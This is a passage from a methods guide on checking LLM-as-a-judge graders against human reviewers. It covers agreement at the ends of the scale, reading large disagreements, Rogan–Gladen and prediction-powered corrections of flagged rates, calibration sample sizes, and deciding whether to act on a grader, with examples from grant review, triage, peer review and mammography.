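average human score = 0.7 × grader's score

with each score measured in standard deviations from its own average. Cases that the grader puts three standard deviations above average will average only 2.1 on human scores. The top case in a batch of 500 would typically be about that far up. If both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the grader overrates such cases by 9 points on average.

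This happens with any imperfect grader, including a human one. A grader with a narrower spread of scores could avoid the average overrating, but it would be no better at picking out the best cases. The formula also assumes that the grader is about as accurate at the top as elsewhere. If some cases get high scores because of a specific fault in the grader, such as a bias toward certain phrases, the drop could be larger.

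Large gaps can also reveal a specific fault. The later version of the foundation's grader scored applications 0.4 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the gaps were normally distributed, only about one application in 600 would have a gap of four points or more. If the foundation found ten in 600, most of them would probably have a cause other than ordinary scatter.

Rangel and Davalos found 36 essays on which at least two-thirds of their models were two or more points away from the human score. The 24 essays that the models scored too low had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 they scored too high had a median of 236, compared with 340 for the whole sample. Across the whole sample, all 18 models tended to score short essays higher than people did and long essays lower.

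The large gaps therefore pointed to a general difference between the models and the human raters, but did not show which scores were right. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the typical model, and Rangel and Davalos acknowledge that models that give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes.

### When the middle of the scale matters more

If the pass mark is in the middle of the scale, cases near it can matter more than those at either end, because a small error changes the result. Borderline cases can also be harder to judge. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies that mostly compared language models with the meetings at which hospital specialists agree on cancer treatment. In one study of brain tumours, ChatGPT-4 agreed well with experts on clear-cut cases but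 tended to recommend too much treatment in intermediate ones.

How much weight borderline cases should get depends on how harmful each error is. The foundation's later grader has about a 47% chance of scoring an application below the threshold of 7 if reviewers gave it 7.5, and about a 9% chance if they gave it 9. If every wrong rejection is equally harmful, as might be true when a pupil fails an exam, the borderline application should get about five times the weight. But if the harm is proportional to how far above 7 reviewers scored the application, the expected harm is similar, at 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.23 and 0.09 × 2 = 0.18.

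The objection is therefore right that disagreements at the ends of the scale don't inherently deserve more attention. The weight given to a disagreement should depend on how much harm an error would do, and in some uses errors in the middle of the scale do the most harm.

### Few cases at the ends

Results for extreme cases often rest on very little evidence. The finding that ChatGPT Health misjudged 52% of emergencies comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in an additional test of 128 answers on four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

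In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same emergencies to six other models and varied the case wording and the answer format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original form, with a letter for urgency | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
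| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own style | One letter | 21% |

*Results of Fraile Navarro and colleagues for four written emergencies.*

Two automated graders had converted the free-text answers into levels of urgency. In the patient-style version, whenever they assigned too low a level, it was "within 24–48 hours". The researchers read the answers on the two emergencies described by symptoms alone and found that the models had told patients to get seen the same day, and often to go straight to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. Much of the 50% therefore came from turning conditional advice into a single level. The models may also have given different advice in different formats, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

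Even a large sample can contain few extreme cases. At the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers, but each accepted only about 43 of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

When few cases fall at the extremes of the scale, the team should oversample them. The extra cases should differ from each other, unlike 16 versions of one asthma attack. If the team can't get more cases, it should report counts and treat the errors as leads to investigate, without relying much on the percentage.

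### How well people agree at the ends

People may also disagree about extreme cases. If they do, the human reference is least reliable where the team most needs it. *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (Kästner, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a human version of a shadow run at a major software engineering conference. Early-career researchers reviewed real submissions as training. They could not see the main committee's reviews until the decisions were out, and their recommendations did not affect those decisions.

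| Shadow committee | Main committee: accept | Main committee: major revision | Main committee: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 2 | 1 | 13 | 16 |
| Major revision | 1 | 5 | 17 | 23 |
| Reject | 6 | 6 | 65 | 77 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 95 | 116 |

*Recommendations and decisions reported by Kästner and colleagues.*

The main committee accepted only 2 of the 16 papers that the shadow committee wanted to accept, hardly more than the 1.2 expected by chance. It also accepted 6 papers that the shadow committee had rejected.

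Kästner and colleagues say the shadow committee was better at spotting weak papers, since it rejected 65 of the 95 that the main committee rejected. But the main committee rejected 82% of all the papers and 84% of those the shadow committee rejected, so a shadow rejection added almost no information. Kappa for the whole table is only about 0.11. The shadow reviewers were still learning and could not ask the authors questions. With only nine accepted papers, chance also had a large influence.

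Experienced reviewers also struggle to agree on the best papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, in which two committees separately reviewed 882 papers. The correlation between their average scores was 0.586. One committee put 29 papers in the top tier and the other 25, but only three were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. If top-tier places had depended only on scores, and the two committees' scores were jointly normal, the lists would have shared about seven papers. The committees also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which may have reduced the overlap.

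Committees can find it as hard to agree on which papers have problems as on which are excellent. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

Agreement can also differ between the top and bottom of the quality scale. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 NeurIPS review was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Reviewers' scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers, most of which eventually appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and correlations tend to be weaker within a group that reviewers have already selected by score.

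A grader that fails to match one committee's favourites may therefore be no worse than a second committee. The team can only tell by getting independent human reviews of the same cases and comparing, at each end of the scale, how well the grader agrees with the reviewers and how well they agree with each other. Mistakes at the extremes still matter when people disagree, because the foundation has to decide which applications to fund. That disagreement makes additional reviews of the highest- and lowest-scoring cases especially valuable.

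### Anthropic's check of the Bloom grader

Anthropic's Bloom generates test conversations and uses a language model to score each one from 1 to 10 for a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy or sabotage. Its main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) therefore cared more about agreement at the extremes than across the whole scale.

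Researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores with those of 11 grader models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. When the researchers divided the scale into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), Opus 4.1 and people agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. The researchers then read the few transcripts that one side had scored low and the other high. They traced these disagreements to causes such as very technical transcripts and different readings of borderline behaviour, and found no systematic error.

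This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.1 can tell clear examples of these behaviours from clear non-examples. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.86 is wide, running from about 0.72 to 0.93. Choosing the best of 11 graders also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, and the researchers had refined the grader's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of the two top models. They chose transcripts from across the range of scores, so the correlation could be lower on ordinary output, where most scores may be similar.

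The closer agreement at the ends is also partly a result of dividing scores into bands. A random error can push a medium score into either of two other bands, but a low or high score can only move in one direction, so agreement would tend to look better at the ends even if the grader were equally accurate everywhere. Bloom's main result depends on whether borderline transcripts get a 6 or a 7, and agreement between people and Opus 4.1 was less consistent in the medium band.

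Forty transcripts are too few to rule out serious faults. If 13 of them were in the high band and people agreed with the grader on all 13, the true rate of disagreement there could still be as high as 21%. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and about three transcripts per behaviour is too few to check the grader on any one of them. Patterns are also hard to see in a handful of large disagreements. If a single fault caused a third of all such disagreements, a sample of five would have a 46% chance of including no more than one example of it. Someone who wants to use Bloom for one behaviour should hand-score a larger set of transcripts that show that behaviour to different degrees.

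### Measuring agreement at the ends

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of reporting agreement by band. The study had three language models mark psychology assignments from three British universities and tested the results on 608 of them.

| Human mark | Average gap between the models' marks and the human mark |
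|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

*Results of Corsi and colleagues, in marks out of 100.*

The models' marks were close to the human marks in the middle of the range and far from them at both ends. Some of this is regression to the mean, because each assignment had only one official mark. If the top group averaged 75, all assignments averaged 63 and two human markers' scores correlated at 0.7, a perfect grader would still appear 3.6 marks too low on the top group. That would explain about a third of the gap. The table also can't show how reliable a model's very high marks are, because it groups assignments only by the human mark.

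A full table of both sets of scores answers both questions. Suppose the foundation's run ends with these results:

| Reviewers' score | Grader: below 4 | Grader: 4 to below 7 | Grader: 7 or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or above | 3 | 51 | 66 | 120 |
| 4 to below 7 | 44 | 320 | 16 | 380 |
| Below 4 | 70 | 28 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | 117 | 399 | 84 | 600 |

Of the 120 applications that reviewers scored 7 or above, the grader put only 66 (55%) in the same band. But of the 84 that the grader scored 7 or above, reviewers agreed on 79%. A high score from this grader is therefore fairly good evidence that an application is strong, but a middling score is poor evidence that it isn't. At the low end, the grader found 70% of the weakest applications, but reviewers agreed with only 60% of its low scores. The foundation should compare pairs of reviewers in the same way to see how much of this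 disagreement is normal between humans.

The team should also report the rate of large disagreements, which it should define before the run. For the foundation, a large disagreement could be a gap of at least three points that puts the two scores on opposite sides of the threshold. The team should break the rate down by whether the grader scored higher or lower than the reviewer, and compare it with the rate between two reviewers. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the models differed from the human score by two or more points on 5% to 18% of essays.

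If the grader will help pick winners, the overlap between its top cases and the reviewers' is more informative than the correlation. The foundation could compare the grader's top 30 of 600 applications with the reviewers' top 30. Two random lists would share 1.5 applications on average. With a correlation of 0.7 and jointly normal scores, the lists would share about 12. A much smaller overlap would suggest that the grader has a particular problem with the top applications, provided that two reviewers' lists overlap more than that.

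None of these measures reflects how serious each error is. Konzmann and colleagues found that only 4 of their 31 studies systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones. In the others, a small difference in dose and a fundamentally wrong treatment could both count as "discordant". Readers of most of these studies therefore can't tell whether a disagreement rate of, say, 20% would be a nuisance or a danger. Only eight studies reported hiding from the assessors which recommendations came from the model.

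Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting too little urgency, too much urgency and major safety errors separately. The severity of the case also matters. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* cites a study in which 14 of 126 assessments recommended too little urgency, but none of them involved life-threatening symptoms.

The foundation can turn its results into a table that weights each error by how serious it is. For example, it could give turning away one strong application the same weight as sending the panel five weak ones.

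| Disagreement | Cases | Cost each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers 7 or above, grader below 7 | 54 | 5 | 270 |
| Reviewers below 7, grader 7 or above | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Different bands, but both below 7 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 144 disagreements do no harm, because the foundation would have turned those applications away under either score. Almost all the harm comes from strong applications that the grader would have turned away. The foundation could make the table more detailed by counting the loss of an application scored 9 as worse than the loss of one scored 7. If it had oversampled some groups, it would also need to weight the counts.

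### Reading every large disagreement

The tables show where the grader fails but not why, so someone has to read every case with a large disagreement. This takes five steps:

1. Mix these cases with a similar number on which the scores were close, so that the reader doesn't know which ones are in dispute and the review can also lower the grader's measured agreement.
2. Have a qualified person who neither reviewed the cases nor built the grader score each one without seeing the earlier scores.
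3. Show that person both earlier scores and the reasons for them, in random order and without saying which came from the grader. If the writing style would give this away, someone else should first reduce both sets of reasons to short notes.
4. Have the person record the most likely cause of each gap.
5. Test each suspected cause by changing only that one thing and running the grader again.

| Cause | Example | Response |
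|---|---|---|
| Missing or damaged input | The grader never received the budget | Repair the input |
| Recording error | The software stored a 10 as a 1 | Repair the software |
| Grader error | The grader counted a planned study as a finished one | Change the prompt, or send such cases to people |
| Reviewer error | A reviewer overlooked an appendix | Record a correction and keep the original score |
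| Unclear rubric | The rubric does not say how to treat joint applications | Rewrite the rubric |
| Difference of opinion | Two experts disagree about the value of a risky idea | Keep both scores |

Whether an automated grader has read a chatbot's advice correctly is a separate question from whether the official answer is right. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor what the chatbot had recommended in 15 disputed answers, and what the right level of urgency was. The doctor agreed with at least one of the two automated graders every time about what the chatbot had recommended, but the doctor's own view of the urgency fell within the official answer range in only six cases. Most of the remaining dispute was about the official answers, not about how the graders had read the advice. This was one doctor's opinion on a small sample chosen to include difficult cases, so it does not show that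 the official answers were wrong.

A second automated grader is a poor substitute for this reader. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap may come from mistakes in the human marks, which would make all three models appear to err in the same direction. Either way, a second model's agreement with the first is weak evidence that the human was wrong.

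The grader's explanations can suggest the cause of a disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's answers on the asthma attack mentioned a warning sign of respiratory failure but gave reasons to discount it, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. But an explanation may not reflect what produced the score, so the fifth step is still necessary.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran such a test on an asthma case of their own, changing only the form of the answer. When five models had to reply with a letter, three of them chose the emergency department in 0%, 16% and 24% of attempts. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. So the answer format was a cause of their failure on this case. But on the original study's emergencies, free text made the measured results worse, so a team that finds a cause in one case has to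 check it on others before changing the grader.

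## Using shadow data to correct the grader's totals

If the grader flags 4% of the company's 10,000 monthly conversations as severe, the company can't report a 4% rate of severe harm, because some of the flags are false alarms and the grader misses some severe conversations. The company can use the human labels in the calibration set to estimate the rate that people would have found if they had reviewed every conversation.

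### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flags are a mixture of severe conversations that the grader catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

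true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The "true rate" here is the rate according to the human reference, so any mistakes the reviewers make remain in it.

Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. With 4% flagged, the corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.87, or about 1.1%. The 10,000 conversations would then include about 115 severe ones, of which the grader would have flagged about 103. The other 297 of its 400 flags would be false alarms.

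If the specificity is 0.96 instead, the corrected rate is zero, and if it is 0.98, the rate is 2.3%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%. When severe cases are rare, one extra false alarm per 100 harmless conversations adds about as many flags as all the severe conversations the grader catches. The company therefore needs a very precise estimate of specificity. Checking 500 harmless conversations gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point would take about 4,500.

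*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative if the flagged share is lower than the false-alarm rate. An estimate of zero or less means that false alarms could explain all the flags, not that there were no severe conversations.

The correction also requires a grader whose results depend on whether the problem is present. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on a company's food-ordering agent that passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although people found 23 defects in them. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula becomes 0 / 0, and no statistical correction can recover a rate from such a result. The language model behind the check had often noted such defects, but the pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules.

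### Counting both sources of sampling error

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The grader scored a limited number of cases, and the team estimated sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes both. It rests on this formula:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

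Here *p* is the flagged share among *n* graded cases, θ is the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity. In the calibration set, people labelled *m*₀ cases negative and *m*₁ positive. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples and cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the company's calibration set is a random sample of 600 conversations, of which about 7 are severe. Without the small-sample adjustments, the 1.1% estimate has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for roughly 90% of the variance, so running the automated grader on more conversations would barely reduce the margin. If the company ignored the uncertainty in the calibration set, it would report a margin of only 0.4 points.

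In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on the raw flagged share almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of error happened to cancel. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

An analyst can also use a bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated classifier to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers randomly redrew the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula each time. The classifier raised 3 false alarms among the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers also corrected the results for pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. They acknowledge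 that they did not test whether the classifier's error rates are the same for those pairs.

### How many calibration cases, and of which kind

Lee and colleagues give an example in which a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 flags 30% of cases. They say that about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 if the number of graded cases is very large.

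The figure of 200 is not a general rule. The corrected rate in this example is zero, so the interval loses its lower half because a rate can't be negative. Even then, the published formula gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13 with 100 cases of each kind, and narrowing it to less than 0.1 takes about 200 of each. If the same grader flagged 50% of cases, the corrected rate would be 33%, and an interval narrower than 0.1 would take about 880 calibration cases in total.

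Choosing how many cases of each kind to include can narrow the interval at no extra cost. Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive method:

1. Label a small pilot set, such as ten positive and ten negative cases.
2. Estimate the error ratio, κ = (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity).
3. Choose the rest so that *m*₀ is about (1/*p* − 1) × √κ times *m*₁.

With the same grader and 50% of cases flagged, κ is 3, so the rule would split 200 cases into about 127 negative and 73 positive. This shrinks the interval from 0.21 to 0.19. For the company's rare severe conversations, the rule gives about 13 times as many harmless cases as severe ones. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of the error ratio.

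The method assumes that the team can find both severe and non-severe conversations, but nobody knows which are which until people have labelled them. If the severe ones come mainly from the grader's flags, the estimate of the grader's sensitivity will be too high unless the analyst weights them. The method is easiest to use after a shadow run in which people labelled every conversation, because the team can sample both kinds at random from those labels and use them to correct the grader's totals for later batches.

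### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It measures the grader's average error in the calibration set and subtracts it from the grader's overall result:

corrected rate = grader's overall rate − (grader's calibration rate − human calibration rate)

Suppose people label 30% of a calibration set positive, while the grader labels 40% of that set and 45% of all cases positive. The grader's rate is 10 points too high on the calibration set, so the corrected rate for all cases is 45% minus 10 points, or 35%.

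The same method works for average scores. If the foundation's grader scores 0.4 points too low in the calibration set, the foundation adds 0.4 to the grader's average over all applications. The standard error is

√(variance of the gaps / *n* + variance of the grader's scores / *N*)

where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *N* the number of other cases. *N* is usually large, so the precision depends mostly on how much the gap between grader and human varies from case to case.

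A later version, PPI++, limits the damage a poor grader can do:

corrected rate = human calibration rate + λ × (grader's overall rate − grader's calibration rate)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method. PPI++ sets λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so when the grader's labels are barely correlated with the human labels, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

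These methods can give different answers from the same data. Suppose the grader labels 45% of all cases positive. In a calibration set of 200 cases, people and the grader both label 50 positive, the grader alone labels another 30 positive, and people alone label another 10 positive, so the grader's rate in that set is 40%. The original method gives a corrected overall rate of 35%, PPI++ gives 33% and Rogan–Gladen gives 38%. The best choice depends on why the grader's two rates differ. If the calibration cases are a random sample of the whole, the difference is due to chance, and a gap this large would occur about one time in seven. All three methods then estimate the same rate, and PPI++ tends to be closest.

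### When the case mix changes

If the calibration cases come from an earlier month, the true rate may have changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction is still valid if the grader's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference is valid only if the grader's average error has stayed the same, and that error usually changes with the true rate.

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 flags 45% of cases in a calibration set where 25% are positive, which is 20 points too many. If the true rate later rises to 50%, the grader flags 60%, which is 10 points too many. The original prediction-powered method still subtracts 20 points and gives 40%. PPI++ gives about 32%, but Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with calibration rates from 25% to 75%.

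Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer a version for this situation that relies on the same assumption as Rogan–Gladen. They tested it on images of plankton, using human labels from 2013 to correct a count for 2014, and the resulting interval contained the true count.

None of these versions is reliable if the cases become harder or easier to grade. For example, if harmful conversations become subtler, the grader's sensitivity will fall, and an old calibration set will not show it. Having people label a fresh random sample from each period solves this problem. Prediction-powered inference is then usually the better choice because its intervals are narrower.

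### Whether the correction is worth the labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the original prediction-powered method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that beats guessing, as long as the calibration and test cases come from the same population. The paper also estimates how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair as calibration data. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original prediction-powered method and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++.

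But an ordinary interval from those 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been only about 0.25 wide, so the graders seem to have added nothing useful. A team should always make this comparison. Here are the standard errors the company could expect from 600 human labels if the true rate of severe conversations is 1.1%:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.84 |
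| Prediction-powered inference, original | 0.73 |
| Human labels alone | 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.39 |
| Human labels, half from flagged cases and half from the rest, weighted | 0.22 |

*The first four methods use a random sample of the 10,000 conversations.*

Two of the corrections do worse than ignoring the grader. The best option uses the grader only to decide which conversations people read, and weights the human labels accordingly. But a sample of 300 unflagged conversations would usually include no severe ones, so the company would still need the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how many severe conversations the grader missed.

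Corrections work better when the grader is accurate and positive cases are common. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. At 90%, the correction does better only when the true rate of positive cases is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

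Kim calculates how many fewer human ratings a study needs when it uses a grader with a correction similar to PPI++. A study that would need 200 human ratings without a grader needs at least 200 × (1 − *R*²) with one, where *R*² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the grader's scores predict. With an *R*² of 0.70, 65 human ratings and 2,000 grader scores are as precise as 200 human ratings, and the study would still need at least 60 human ratings however many grader scores it added. A correlation of 0.70 gives an *R*² of only 0.49, so the study would need about 107 human ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels in its software, because prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are few of them.

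Evidence from real data also favours using the grader's scores to choose the sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided cases into ten groups by score and drew the same proportion from each. On three collections of human preferences, estimates from simple random samples of the same size had 7% to 62% more squared error. With the sample divided this way, the best fixed linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

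Taking more human labels from groups where the grader seemed uncertain was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, this method's effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader was almost certain that one group of answers was well supported, so the method cut that group's human labels from 25 to 5. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported. A team that has not tested its grader's confidence should therefore sample every group in proportion to its size to estimate an overall rate.

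Landesberg and Narayan recommend dividing a budget between human labels and grader scores so that the share spent on labels matches the share of the variance that comes from calibration. By this rule, their study should have had human labels for about 17% of its cases instead of 5%.

### One calibration set for two models

Comparing two chatbots is harder than estimating one rate, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when a team calibrates the grader on one chatbot's answers and applies the correction to both.

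The correction is risky because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. If the flagged share is wrong by one percentage point, the corrected rate is wrong by 1.1 points when *J* is 0.87 and by 10 points when *J* is 0.10. Errors in specificity grow in a similar way.

Fiedler compared Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two other models graded the reasoning behind each answer, with the final choice removed. According to the answer key, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a gap of 4.8 points.

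| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

*Estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in Fiedler's biology test, in percentage points. The true lead was +4.8.*

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its 95% intervals were entirely below zero, which put Gemma behind (−49.3 to −19.4 with Mistral Large). Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It accepted 69.9% of all Gemma's answers, and its specificity on Qwen's was 0.395. Putting Qwen's figures into the formula gives Gemma an accuracy of (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.988 + 0.395 − 1), or about 24%, but its real accuracy was 76.6%.

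Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan–Gladen interval still ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because *J* for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead. With such a poor grader, PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration labels, so the one-third of questions that Fiedler used for calibration probably happened to favour Gemma.

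Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. Those figures were a clear warning in the biology test but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero for both graders. The two models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A small difference in *J* is therefore not enough to justify a shared calibration set. The same problem could arise when a team compares two languages, two groups of users or two months, so the team should have people label a random sample from each.

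### Totals and individual scores

All these methods correct totals but leave individual scores as wrong as before. Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference change only the figure in the summary, whereas adding a constant to a harsh grader's scores changes what happens to each application.

In the foundation's run, the grader had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 96.25% for strong applications, meaning those that reviewers scored 7 or above. If it passes 100 of 600 applications in the next round, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the number of strong applications is about 151. The grader would have passed about 83 of them, along with 17 weaker ones. The other 68 strong applications would be among the 500 it turned away, and the correction cannot identify them.

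The same limit applies to corrections of a whole distribution of scores. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers with six possible recommendations and a grader that favoured the middle of the scale. The grader gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. For the 50 papers that deserved a "strong accept", the correction moved the estimate from 43 to 57, which was no closer to the true count. The conference could not have identified those 50 papers even from a perfect count.

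## Deciding whether to act on the grader, and checking it afterwards

After a shadow run, the organisation can reject the grader, repair and retest it, collect more data, or approve it for limited use.

| Pattern in the results | Usual decision |
|---|---|
| Average agreement is good, but the grader misses severe cases and nobody can explain why | Reject it for any use in which people would never see the cases it misses |
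| The grader is too harsh by the same amount across the scale, or its misses have a known cause | Repair it and rerun it on fresh cases |
| Results are good overall, but one criterion or group has too few cases | Extend the run for that criterion or group, and leave it to people until then |
| Only part of the scale is reliable, such as very low scores | Allow a limited use based on that part |

### Rejecting or repairing the grader

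Unless someone knows why a grader misses severe cases, nobody can tell which future cases it is likely to miss. The company's grader flagged about 70% of severe conversations, so the company should not let it close the unflagged ones without review. But whether the grader is useful also depends on how the company reviews conversations now. If its reviewers read 800 random conversations a month, they would find about 21 of the estimated 258 severe ones, whereas 180 of the 300 conversations the grader flagged were severe. The company could reject the grader as a filter and still use it to choose some of the conversations that people read.

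A stable offset is easier to correct. The foundation can add 0.4 points to every score if the gap is similar for weak and strong applications and from month to month. It then needs fresh applications to confirm that the correction works.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of Google's AI system at 12 London screening sites. The system read 9,266 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays) without influencing anyone's care. It ranked them as well as it had ranked stored ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times, but it would have recalled far more women for further tests than the first human reader did. The limit was two percentage points above that reader's recall rate. After about two weeks, the team had to raise the system's threshold, then continued with new cases.

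| | AI, before | Human, before | AI, after | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

*Share of women recalled by the AI system and the first human reader, before and after the change of threshold.*

The repair brought one service just within the limit but left the other 5.3 points above its human reader. The team could learn this only by testing on new cases. The original threshold came from images about eight years old. Kelly and colleagues suspect that newer X-ray machines, more selective human readers and a different mix of patients all contributed to the problem.

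In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), language-model graders preferred AI-written sections of academic papers to expert-written versions 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. The researchers reworked the graders' rubrics using a training set of expert-written sections, and the new rubrics scored the human writing higher on papers outside that set. But the method assumes that the human version is better, so the new rubrics may partly reward signs of human authorship. Blind comparisons by human readers would help to show whether they do.

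### Extending the run or allowing a limited use

An extension can take a long time. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing sensitivity to within five percentage points in one group of patients requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. Their silent run of about eight weeks included only 73 such cancers in total. At that pace, a group that made up a tenth of the women would need three to four years to reach the required number. The team should set the size of the extension in advance, as with the original run.

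The foundation's grader passed only 55% of strong applications, short of the 90% the plan required, so it can't replace the reviewers. Its lowest scores are more useful. Of the 117 applications it scored below 4, reviewers scored only three (2.6%) at 7 or above, though the true share could be as high as about 7%. The foundation could give these applications one reviewer instead of two, and add the second only if the first gives a score of 6 or above. That would save up to 39 of the 400 review hours. Because the foundation chose this use after seeing the results, it should test the approach in the next round by still sending a random share of the low-scoring applications to both reviewers.

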